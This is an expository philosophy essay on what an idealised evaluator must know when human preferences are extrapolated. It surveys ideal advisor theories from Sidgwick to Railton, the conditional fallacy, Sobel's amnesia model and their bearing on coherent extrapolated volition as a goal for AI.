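# What information an idealised evaluator should have when human preferences are extrapolated

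## What does it mean to ask what someone would want if they knew more?

Preference extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want after certain changes, such as learning more or thinking for longer. Philosophers use it to say what is good for people, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed using it to say what a powerful AI system should aim at. Both appeal to an idealised evaluator, an imagined and improved version of a person or group whose judgements serve as the standard for the real one.

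The usual reason for asking this question is that people sometimes want things out of ignorance. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach. The obvious fix is to ask what they would want if they knew what was in the glass. The paper traces this approach back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton later wrote their own versions.

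Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, a view philosophers now call ideal advisor theory. The extra step is needed because the informed self's own wants may not suit the actual person. For example, someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no wish to look them up.

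*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. A system that follows informed preferences does what the person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. It is the proposal that an AI should first act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

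Every proposal for extrapolating preferences needs an information condition, which states what the evaluator knows and remembers, and how, in what order and by whom the information is presented. In simple cases nobody notices this condition.

### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the essay that introduced CEV, gives the simplest case. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the person he is asking knows that the diamond is in B.

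Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not get him what he wanted. Yudkowsky describes the problem in several ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, he will predictably wish he had chosen the other one, and he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. If Fred had known one simple fact, which box held the diamond, he would have asked for box B.

This correction seems harmless because it changes Fred's beliefs and leaves his values alone. Suppose Fred gives box A a 70% chance of holding the diamond, and that a diamond is worth 1 to him and an empty box 0. Box A is then worth 0.7 to him and box B 0.3, so he asks for A. If we replace his probabilities with the truth, that the diamond is in box B, then A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so he asks for B. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky describes the general method in much the same way,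 as separating what a person ultimately values from what they believe about the world, replacing the old beliefs with better ones, and running the decision again.

It also helps that anyone can check the correction by opening the box, and that Fred would accept it as soon as he heard it. He ends up wanting B whether he learns the fact from a friend, from an X-ray or by lifting the lid.

Yudkowsky then gives a harder example, in which Fred is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. (Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean a very powerful AI that reliably does something good for humanity.) In this example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from an invented place called the Islets of Langerhans, where nobody has heard of AI. To answer, he would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills rather than a single missing fact. He would also need answers to moral questions that he does not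 yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Even a successful crash course would take years.

The method that worked for the boxes is hard to apply here. Fred has no settled values over different AI designs, since he has no idea what they are, and the education that teaches him about them will also shape the standards he judges them by. Yudkowsky accepts that "different Everett branches of Fred" (parallel histories in one interpretation of quantum mechanics) would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs. He gives no argument that the AIs would differ, and different code alone would prove little, since two programmers can write different programs for the same purpose. But the claim is plausible, because two students of similar background can leave different teachers with different convictions. Yudkowsky also wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any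 of those future Freds.

Fred's present wishes can still be relevant to outcomes he does not understand. He has never seen a paperclip and does not know what a solar system is, yet he plainly would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the cases by their distance and spread. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance wish once they heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. The diamond involves almost no distance or spread, and the AI question involves a good deal of both. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating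 and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

### Idealising a person and extrapolating a person

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two ways to arrive at a Fred who can answer the question about AI. To idealise Fred is to imagine a version of him with certain ideal traits, such as knowing every consequence of everything he believes, or thinking infinitely fast. To extrapolate him is to start from Fred as he is and ask what he would be like after certain changes or experiences. An extrapolated Fred need not be ideal in any respect; a Fred who had only spent a year in a library would count. But he must result from a process that began with the real Fred, whereas we can simply stipulate an idealised Fred's traits. Muehlhauser and Williamson then use "idealised" loosely for both, and the term "idealised evaluator" also covers both.

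This difference affects what the information condition must specify. An extrapolated Fred has a history, so someone must say what he learned first and what he had forgotten by the end. An idealised Fred has no history, but this only partly avoids those questions, because many different people, some bold and some cautious, could fit the description "Fred, but knowing everything about AI". A course of learning would have caused Fred to become one of them in particular, but whoever idealises him must stipulate which one is meant.

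Yudkowsky doubted that either operation would be enough. He wrote in the same comment that extrapolation, as the footnote defines it, sounded to him like surgery followed by prediction. He thought an accurate model of how a person decides would be too messy to give consistent advice just because someone had added knowledge to it or run it forward. He preferred to speak of construing a volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which he contributed, lists three directions the construal can take: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge together with some added self-control. In its example, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you have imagined what your friend would ask for if they could see the shelf.

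### Two jobs for the evaluator

Suppose the improved Fred says pineapple would be good for the actual Fred. He might be doing either of two things, and the difference matters a great deal.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends theories on which a thing is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. In Sobel's own example, he has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. His present indifference does not show that pineapple would do him no good, because on these theories the desire he would have if he knew the taste makes pineapple good for him.

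The idealised evaluator might instead be reporting something that was true anyway, just as a good doctor's opinion is a guide to an illness that exists whatever the doctor thinks. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* makes the same distinction in welfare economics, between the view that satisfying a person's preferences constitutes their welfare and the view that preferences are only evidence of it.

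Adding information makes obvious sense if a person's desires are only a guide to what is good for her, but less so if her desires are what make things good for her. The philosopher David Enoch turned this into an objection, which Sobel sets out before answering it. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a new battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. Similarly, if Fred's desires make things good for him, it is unclear why we should improve Fred by informing him. Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like, so that her desire is a response to the option itself and not to a mistaken picture of it. That is a fair reason for letting someone taste the pineapple, but it doesn't settle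 what to do when two equally accurate courses of learning would leave her wanting different things.

The jobs also allow for different amounts of error. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that a definition of a person's good has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. They read CEV applied to one person as having the more modest task of helping an AI find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to that person. An occasional wrong answer is therefore enough to refute the definition, but it only makes CEV a somewhat less accurate guide.

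Some theories use an idealised evaluator both to define what is right and to provide evidence about it. On Arbital's account, the word "right", when you use it, means the outcome of extrapolating your present mind. Nobody can run that extrapolation in full, but an approximation would be evidence of its outcome. If a trustworthy and sufficiently intelligent AI ran an approximation and told you that after long thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

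### Five choices in the information condition

Sobel compares informing an evaluator to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil whichever flavour comes first. Extended slightly, the comparison illustrates everything that an information condition has to specify.

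An account of what someone would want if they knew more must specify which facts the evaluator has. The most ambitious answer is full information, meaning every fact relevant to the choice. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service suggests a more modest standard, everything the person is capable of knowing. Neither guarantees attractive results. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a fully informed and perfectly efficient reasoner could still have any aim, including harming himself or others.

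Form is the way a person learns the facts. A taster could read a food's label or eat a spoonful, and even a complete and correct label might not tell her what she needs to know. The classic definitions differ on form, judging by the passages Muehlhauser and Williamson quote. Harsanyi asks for "all the relevant factual information". Rawls has the person consider what it would be like to carry out each plan of life. Railton wants the evaluator "fully and vividly informed", which a list of true sentences could not achieve.

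The order in which an idealised evaluator has experiences may affect how it judges them. Lemon sorbet tastes different after chocolate than after toothpaste. Arguments and friendships may also seem different depending on what came before, and their effects are harder to clear away before the next one.

The selector is whoever or whatever decides what information reaches the evaluator. In the tasting, someone chose what to put on the table, and Sobel notes that a double-blind test can keep the designer from peeking at the answer they want. Arbital's version of extrapolation lets a person hear more arguments only if the arguments are not "hacking my brain"; a superintelligent AI might find patterns of rotating pixels that change a viewer's mind without giving any reason. Someone or something must therefore separate valid arguments from those that merely persuade, and if an AI does this, it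 influences the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems already in use, so these systems help produce the signals they were built to satisfy.

Retention is what the evaluator still remembers at the moment of judging. A taster who has forgotten all but the last two flavours can compare only those two, however many she tried. Sobel considered an evaluator who lives many lives in turn, loses the memory of each before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

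None of the definitions from Sidgwick to Railton, as Muehlhauser and Williamson quote them, mentions the order in which the evaluator learns facts, who selects those facts, or whether the evaluator remembers them. The omission is understandable, because no fact can be held back from an evaluator who ends up knowing everything and forgetting nothing. But even then, order and selection are irrelevant only if people who end up knowing the same things also end up wanting the same things, however they learned them.

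### Three kinds of convergence

Writers on the subject often hope that extrapolation will converge. The word covers at least three different hopes.

Settling means that one evaluator's judgement stops changing. For example, a woman wavers between pistachio and lemon all summer, decides on pistachio in September, and no later tasting changes her mind.

Route-independence means that one person reaches the same judgement whatever the order or path of learning. Here there is an exact model, at least for beliefs. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) defines "informational path independence" as the condition that, whenever an event B lies inside a broader event A,

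$$(\mathscr{C}_A)_B = \mathscr{C}_B$$

where the left side stands for the agent's beliefs after learning A and then B, and the right side for the beliefs after learning B straight away. An agent who starts from a single set of probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule always meets the condition. Take a fair die. Learn that the roll was even, and the chance of a six becomes one in three; learn next that it was a four or a six, and the chance becomes one in two. Someone who heard only the second report would also say one in two. When the order does matter, the agent shows a primacy effect if the earlier information counts for more and a recency effect if the later does. Agents who work with several sets of probabilities at once can fail the condition, depending on how they update. And the theorem covers beliefs only. The Fred who studies for years is changing what he cares about along with what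 he believes, and no rule of probability promises that his wants will come out the same by every road.

Extrapolation might lead people to the same judgement on some questions but not on others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly all human beings, suitably extrapolated, might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but might still disagree about the best pizza toppings. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

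One kind of convergence can occur without the others. Each of the many Freds could finish his education, design his AI and never change his mind again, even if his final views depended on the route he took to them. Two people could each have preferences that don't depend on the order in which they taste the flavours, and still like different ones. A married couple might agree at every moment but keep changing their opinions together.

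Beliefs can converge in all three ways and still be wrong about the facts. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) observes that the words "if we knew more" presuppose accuracy, which people can check against the world. Suppose the diamond is in box B, but a forged chart that has hung in every hut on Fred's island for generations puts it in box A, and the islanders' songs and stories all derive from that chart. Whatever order Fred studies these sources in, he will come to favour A and stay there, and every islander will agree with him.

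## Should the evaluator know every fact, or only the facts a person could have?

The islanders with the forged chart all choose the wrong box because every source they can consult is wrong. An idealised evaluator who learned everything available on the island would make the same mistake, but one who knew every fact would not. Philosophers who have proposed information conditions disagree about which evaluator to imagine. Most also think that knowing a fact is not enough.

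### Five information conditions

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considers people who want what they know is bad for them, such as a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him. The man already has the relevant fact, but he has only foreseen the bad effects, not "fore-felt" them, so they do too little to change what he wants. Sidgwick therefore asks for a forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual".

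A man may have no regrets and still have chosen badly, because some conduct changes what people want. He might live out "the life of a contented pig" and never know that he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore considered defining a man's good as what he would desire now, before his conduct has changed him, if the consequences of every line of conduct open to him were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". He thought this definition intelligible and admissible, and noted that it relies only on facts, not judgements of value. But he found it closer to common sense to say that a person's good carries a dictate of reason, so he preferred to define it as what the person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

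According to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), a person's good is determined by a rational plan of life. In the definition that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, this is the plan the person would choose after using all the relevant facts to reflect carefully on "what it would be like to carry out these plans".

Richard Brandt set a lower standard in 1979. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, explains that a desire passes Brandt's test for rationality if the person would keep it after taking in, "in an ideally vivid way", every relevant piece of information available to her. This includes whatever she could in theory learn through the scientific theories and methods of her time. She must receive the information while alert, in plenty of detail and without doubting it, more than once if necessary. Brandt called this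 procedure cognitive psychotherapy, so Velleman (1988) calls the person who goes through it the patient.

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". He contrasted these with manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. He thought that sadism, envy and malice might remain among people's true preferences, so he used a separate rule to exclude them from his measure of what is good for society.

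Peter Railton's evaluator knows the most. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton's description of A+, an improved version of an ordinary person, A. A+ has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, including the laws that govern them.

| Author | Facts the evaluator has | How the evaluator takes them in | What determines the person's good |
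|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The consequences of every open line of conduct | In imagination, with feeling | What he would now desire |
| Rawls | All relevant facts | By careful reflection on what each plan would be like | The plan he would choose |
| Brandt | Relevant facts available to the science of the day | Vividly, without doubt, repeatedly if necessary | Which desires survive |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | With the greatest care, in a suitable state of mind | What he would prefer |
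| Railton | All facts about himself and his circumstances | Vividly, with no errors of reasoning | What he would want his actual self to want |

None of these evaluators can be given facts about what is good for the person, so "every fact" must mean every fact except those. If the facts included "marriage would be good for her", the evaluator would only be repeating it, and the definition would be circular. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises the matter as a version of an old puzzle from Plato: is something in my interests because my idealised self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interests? If these definitions are to explain what a person's good is, they need the first answer.

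### Why stop at the facts of one's own time?

Suppose a woman in 1915 wants to drink radium water for her health, and scientists have so far found no harm in it. Her desire survives however vividly and often she reviews the available evidence, so on Brandt's account the desire is rational and satisfying it is good for her. But the radium will damage her bones even though scientists have not yet discovered this effect.

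The lecture notes question why Brandt lets only scientifically established facts count against a desire, when other facts are just as true. If we correct a person's desires because she is ignorant, it seems arbitrary to correct for her own ignorance but not for her whole generation's. The one attraction of Brandt's limit is that a real person could come close to meeting it. But the radium case makes the limit hard to defend, and the natural next step is to give the evaluator all the facts.

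Loeb (1995) argued that full-information theories owe their appeal to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that no single theory can do justice to both. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the first as the internalist principle, that how well things go for a person depends substantially on what she desires, and the second as the epistemic principle, that it depends substantially on how well informed she is.

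Brandt's version fits the internalist principle, since the desires that count are the woman's own, tested against information she could have. But it leaves out the fact about radium, which plainly matters. Railton's version includes that fact, but the desires that count belong to someone with far greater knowledge and powers, called "Super Sally" in the notes. Basing a person's good on her desires was partly meant to explain why she is motivated to pursue it, and Super Sally's desires may not motivate the woman at all.

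The radium case does not raise this second problem. The woman wants to be healthy, and if she learned what radium does, she would pour the water away. Learning this would correct her choice of means without changing her ends. Murphy (1999) even suggests that people who base well-being on desires should reconsider their shared assumption that they need hypothetical desires. In this case they arguably don't, because her actual desire for health already counts against drinking the water.

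The problem is more serious when knowledge gives a person new ends. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self's desire to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton avoids the simplest form of this objection by appealing to what the mathematician wants the labourer to want. But the mathematician might want the labourer to take up mathematics, and the labourer might not care.

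Railton has a partial answer. In a passage that *Ideal Decisions* quotes, he observes that people who wonder whether something they desire is really good for them usually feel that they know too little about it, themselves or the world. Such people already want a better-informed opinion, so the evaluator's view answers a question they are asking. Rosati, whom Shemmer quotes, likewise allowed in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that an informed self could have authority if it addressed the concerns that led us to consult it, though she and Sobel both doubted that anyone could be fully informed. This answer helps with a labourer who lies awake wondering whether he has missed something, but not with one who is content.

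### The film times and the conditional fallacy

Giving the evaluator every fact causes another difficulty, even if it gives her no new ends. Take the earlier example of someone who wants to see a film, and call her Ana. If Ana were fully informed, she would already know that the film starts at 8.15, so she would not want to look up the times. If something is good for Ana only if she would want it when fully informed, then looking up the times is not good for her, which is absurd.

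Imagining Ana fully informed removes the ignorance that made looking up the times worthwhile. Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it when they define a thing by what would happen under a certain condition and overlook that the condition would itself change the thing. Shope found the mistake in the work of several epistemologists, in Rawls's definition of "good" and in some theories that define morality by the reactions of an ideal observer. The fallacy affects anything worth doing only because we have limits, such as asking for directions, taking a class or checking a calculation twice.

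Egonsson (2006) connects a similar problem with Shope's. A parent is buying a record for a daughter who wants hard rock. The parent believes that classical music would give her deeper and more intense experiences if she gave it a chance, so her informed preference would be for the classical record. But she would need training to become informed in this way, and the parent knows that she will not go through it. The classical record therefore fits the preference she would have after training, but she will receive it without that training.

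Railton's wording deals with these cases by separating the person who judges from the person whose good is judged. He asks what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's actual circumstances. Suikkanen explains that changes to the idealised self then don't alter the situation being evaluated. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* reports that Sobel turned to an ideal advisor for a similar reason, because the reasons a person has because she is not ideal might otherwise "get lost or altered". The informed Ana knows that the actual Ana doesn't know the times, and wants her to look them up. The informed daughter might tell her parent to buy the hard rock, and perhaps to play something classical in the car.

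This change takes the person's ignorance into account, but an advisor who does not share that ignorance can still give strange advice. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to insure her house. Her informed self knows that the house will never burn down, and so may want her to keep the money. That is a reasonable judgment of what will turn out best for Ana, because the policy would never pay out, but it is a poor guide to what she should do now, since she has no way of knowing that the house is safe.

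The same gap appears in the film example. The informed Ana could want the actual Ana to look up the times, or to just feel like being at the cinema at 8.15. Railton's definition does not specify which, and the actual Ana has no reason to want to be there at 8.15 unless someone tells her when the film starts.

### What the informed self could pass on

Shemmer criticises Railton by asking how the actual person is supposed to acquire the recommended desire. He imagines that he is about to drink from a glass that he thinks holds gin but that holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His informed self supposedly wants him to want not to drink it. But a moment ago he wanted to drink it, and he has learned nothing since. If his desire suddenly changed for no reason he could see, he would suffer what Shemmer calls a "psychological rift", which no reasonable advisor would wish on him except in an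 emergency.

If the advisor instead imagines that the person she advises has all her information, he would be just like her, and the theory would lose the distinction between what is good for her and what is good for him. If she imagines that he learns only what she wants him to want, he might adopt the desire naturally, but she would still need a standard for deciding what to recommend. That standard can't be benevolence, because being benevolent means promoting his well-being, which is what the theory is trying to define.

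Shemmer therefore lets the informed self want the actual person to have a desire only if it would be rational for the person to adopt it on learning of the informed self's wish. The person need not understand the justification if someone they could reasonably trust would understand it.

Some advice easily passes this test. If the glass holds petrol, somebody could show him evidence of this, and he would rather not die. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tasted vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that tasting vanilla caused the informed self's preference without justifying it. That preference gives him a reason to want vanilla only if vanilla serves something he already wants.

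Even where such a connection exists, the actual person may be unable to check it. His informed self might report that mango gives exactly the delight he once got from a favourite ice cream, but nobody can compare the two feelings. The informed self's preferences may also keep changing, because each further moment of life brings a new experience, so full information does not guarantee settling in the previous section's sense. Shemmer concludes that the informed self's advice can rest only on the aims the actual person has or should have, together with publicly available information about how to achieve them.

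This puts Shemmer's view between Brandt's and Railton's. The fact about radium counts because evidence could in principle have persuaded the woman in 1915, even if no laboratory had yet produced that evidence. A taste she could acquire only by living differently does not count.

Shemmer admits that this limit conflicts with ordinary judgements about well-being. In his example, he is in the mood for an action film, sees the latest Bond film and has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama, and most of us would say that seeing one would have been better for him. But he wanted a good action film and the Bond film was one, so nothing he could have learned beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind. The restricted theory therefore cannot explain why the drama would have been better.

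Shemmer gives two more troubling examples. In one, a gay man's informed self has become a homophobe after his first heterosexual relationship, and wants the actual man to start changing his desires. In the other, a homophobe's informed self has lost his prejudice after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, and wants the actual man to lose his. Shemmer's restriction rules out both pieces of advice, because neither man has good grounds to accept what his informed self wants for him. This protects the first man, but it denies the second man advice that Shemmer thinks would greatly improve his life.

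Shemmer may be too strict about what advice can convey. If you enjoyed all ten films a friend recommended, you have a fairly good reason to try the eleventh, and anyone can check the friend's record. You can also find out whether you like mango by tasting one. Shemmer refuses to rely on a general desire for pleasure, because he thinks desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. But people do want to enjoy their evenings, and a theory that starts from what people actually want can hardly ignore this. If we count that desire, the informed self can recommend the drama. The homophobe is a harder case, because he would take his informed self's new feelings as a sign that something had gone wrong.

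### Facts about where a desire came from

Railton's A+ knows A's history, so he knows why A has the desires he has. Brandt's patient knows as much about why she has her own desires as the science of her time can tell her. It isn't obvious what either should do with this information.

Suppose a woman learns that she wants to be a barrister because her father only ever praised lawyers. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, she would think about this fact vividly and repeatedly. Brandt would call her desire irrational if it faded and rational if it survived. But this test shows only how the fact affects her desire, not whether it is a good reason to give the desire up. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare question whether exposure to truths really corrects desires. Someone who keeps picturing how bees regurgitate nectar to make honey may stop wanting honey, even though they were never mistaken about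 its taste.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe more exactly how the origin of an attitude might discredit it. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have made you believe it either way. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to values. They hold that our values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track truths about what is right or good. Some of these arguments target all moral values, and others only a few, such as self-interest or the preference for our own species. Dale and Saad stress that it is extremely controversial whether any of these arguments are sound.

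The pill argument works only if there is a truth independent of the belief. If an evaluator's desires are evidence of what is good for her, then learning that they have an unreliable source weakens that evidence. If her desires make things good for her, it is less clear what their origin could show. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where debunking fails because people's attitudes determine what is polite. Learning that forks go on the left because of a historical accident would give us no reason to think they belong on the right.

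But once a theory relies on the attitudes of an informed evaluator, the origins of those attitudes can matter again. In Dale and Saad's example, moral facts are whatever people's moral attitudes would settle into after reflecting with full information. Someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but this reflection would eliminate the belief because of certain facts about how it evolved. Evidence for those evolutionary facts is then evidence that the belief is false.

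In this example, the evolutionary facts count against the belief because people would drop it after reflecting on them. But two people might learn that their dislike of waste helped their ancestors through famines, and one might give it up while the other felt grateful for it. Dale and Saad note that people might want to take debunking arguments into account, or might defer to experts who do. Either way, the result depends on both the facts and what the evaluator counts as good evidence.

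Leaving out the facts about origins would be difficult. Dale and Saad point out that, for AI systems, the relevant premises are likely to be scattered throughout large bodies of data, and that removing them could damage the system's reasoning about other things. A system that noticed the gap might also infer that someone had hidden the facts because they would justify changing its values, and change them for that reason. An idealised evaluator who knew everything else could draw the same inference.

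Including these facts also carries a risk. Dale and Saad worry that an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice came from tribal instincts might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. So an evaluator who knows where her desires came from also needs a way to decide which origins discredit a desire, which none of the five definitions provides.

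## Can one person take in what it is like to live every option?

Sidgwick wanted the evaluator to feel the consequences of each choice in imagination, and Railton wanted her information to be vivid as well as full. That is easy when the choice is between drinking water and drinking bleach, but much harder when the options are whole lives. Suppose Nora is twenty and could enter a convent, join the merchant navy or stay on her parents' farm. The fully informed Nora would have to know what it is like to live each life before she could say which she wants the actual Nora to want.

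In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubted that a single mind could hold the experience of living every option, and concluded that the full-information approach was "unworkable". Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 essay collection *From Valuing to Value*, calls this the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years. Subjectivism is the view that things are good for people because people favour them, and Sobel holds it himself.

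### Reading about a life and living it

Muehlhauser and Williamson present the argument as having two premises: that only a person who has experienced certain lives can judge them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

The requirement that an evaluator experience the options predates Sobel. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of competent judges, which Sobel later described as an inspiration for full-information theories. Under this test, if someone is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her.

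Even a very good description of life in the convent would not make Nora acquainted enough with it. Someone could give her ten thousand accurate pages covering the prayers, the food, the quarrels and her own pulse at every hour. But when she reads that the nun feels at peace, she has to imagine that peace from what she has felt so far, and at twenty the nearest thing may be a quiet evening after haymaking. She would therefore misunderstand the description even though it was true.

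The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experiences" for experiences such as becoming a parent, emigrating or going to war, because people cannot properly imagine the new life in advance. In a co-written chapter, Paul observes that people readily use ratings from sites like TripAdvisor for important decisions, but are reluctant to make the biggest ones in such an impersonal way. That reluctance may be a mistake. If nine in ten women who entered the convent were glad they did, Nora has decent reason to expect to be glad too, and she may never get better evidence. But if Nora's own informed preference is what makes a life good for her, other women's preferences cannot take its place.

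The premise applies only to some lives. Nora can surely judge from a description whether she would like the farm better with a new tractor. But the premise is plausible for the convent and the sea, and an evaluator with full information has to judge those lives too.

### Living the lives one after another

Suppose, then, that the idealised Nora lives all three lives in turn and remembers the earlier ones. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls this the serial version and shows that memories of earlier lives change the experience of later ones. If 1963 occurs in each of a person's possible lives, the assassination of John F. Kennedy will shock her only in the first life she lives. In every later life she will expect it, so she will not feel the shock that the person living that life would have felt.

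The same would happen to most of what matters in a life. A nun who remembers thirty years at sea is not living the life of a nun who went from the farm to the convent and never saw a port. Only the first life in the series is lived without memories of another, so the order matters. Three lives can be ordered in six ways, and ten lives in more than three and a half million.

A taster can cleanse her palate between ice cream flavours, and an evaluator could do the equivalent between lives by forgetting. Sobel thought this the most plausible way for her to gain the experience she needs. In his amnesia model, Nora lives the first life without knowing that she is an evaluator. She then loses all memory of it and lives the next, and so on until she has lived every life open to her. At the end she recovers all the memories at once and gives her advice. Campbell compares each life to a dream that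 seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking.

The model makes memory part of the information condition, because Nora can live the same lives under different rules about what she remembers. If she remembers everything throughout, she can compare the lives but has not experienced them as they would have been. If she forgets each life permanently, she experiences them all properly but cannot compare them. She can do both only if she forgets each life and later recovers faithful memories of it. Campbell therefore requires her to recall how each moment felt at the time, whatever she thought of it later. Ordinary memory does not work like this, since it favours the high points and the ending.

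### When the memories come back

Sobel doubted that even accurate memories would be enough. Suppose Nora's peace in the convent rested on her belief that God heard her. At the end of the process she remembers that belief, but she also remembers being a cheerful atheist at sea, and she may no longer hold it. She remembers being at peace but now sees that peace as something of a delusion. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, the problem is that suddenly recollecting a life from one perspective may be very unlike living it from another. The amnesia stops Nora's other lives from affecting how she experiences each one, but once it lifts, they can affect how she remembers it.

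A change of outlook does not always spoil a memory. Adults no longer believe in Father Christmas, but most can still say that the Christmases when they did were happy. Nora, however, has to decide which life she wants as well as say how happy the nun was, and she will decide with the outlook she has gained from all the lives together.

Recovering the memories of so many lives at once might also drive the evaluator insane. The obvious reply is to stipulate that she stays sane, just as we stipulate that she reasons well. Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that perhaps anyone similar enough to Nora to set the standard for her good would go mad, in which case no suitable evaluator exists. Nobody knows what remembering a thousand lives would do to a person, so this is only a possibility. But the more we strengthen the evaluator's mind to keep her sane, the less she resembles Nora, whom she is supposed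 to advise.

Sobel's remaining worry is that the evaluator, having got used to something much better, might decide that the actual Nora would be better off dead. Some lives may really be that bad, and an evaluator would be right to recognise one. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare the evaluator Sobel worries about to someone who has suffered severe mental damage in an accident and can see their present life only as a decline from the old one. The farm might give Nora decades of modest contentment, and the fact that another version of her had known a better life would not make those years less pleasant.

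An ideal reasoner would have no error to correct here, because she knows exactly how it feels to live on the farm. If her preferences determine what is good for Nora, there is no separate fact about Nora's good for them to get wrong. To call them biased, we need some other way of knowing that the farm is a decent life, and then it is unclear why we needed her advice.

### Which Nora?

All this assumes that there is one Nora to inform, but her outlook changes as she ages. Sobel called the resulting problem "too many voices". If we inform Nora as she is at twenty and again as she is at fifty, the two evaluators may give conflicting advice, even if each has reached a settled view. Campbell adds that we might think a person best qualified to judge at the end of her life. Since Nora at twenty could reach that point by many different paths, we would have to consult an enormous number of her possible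 older selves.

Choosing one age looks arbitrary, and showing that all the ages agree would take a substantial argument. The other option is to combine the evaluators' views. Suppose the evaluator based on Nora at twenty gives the sea 9 points and the convent 4, while the one based on Nora at fifty gives the sea 3 and the convent 7. The sea wins by 12 to 11. But if each of the older Nora's points represents a preference twice as strong, we should double her numbers, and the convent wins by 18 to 15. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, but within a single life.

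Even at one age, a person may have more than one idealised version. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Velleman argues that no actual person is capable of knowing everything, so we would have to alter a person's psychology before she could. We could do this in many different ways, and the resulting people might want different things.

Rosati raised a deeper doubt about whether the evaluator could have a point of view at all. She questions the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them all at the same time, because people take in information through their own personalities, which affect what they notice, what moves them and what they remember. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates the difficulty by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice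 cream will have the same tastes whichever she eats, but someone deciding whether to live attentively and with sympathy for others or to stay firmly obtuse is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle.

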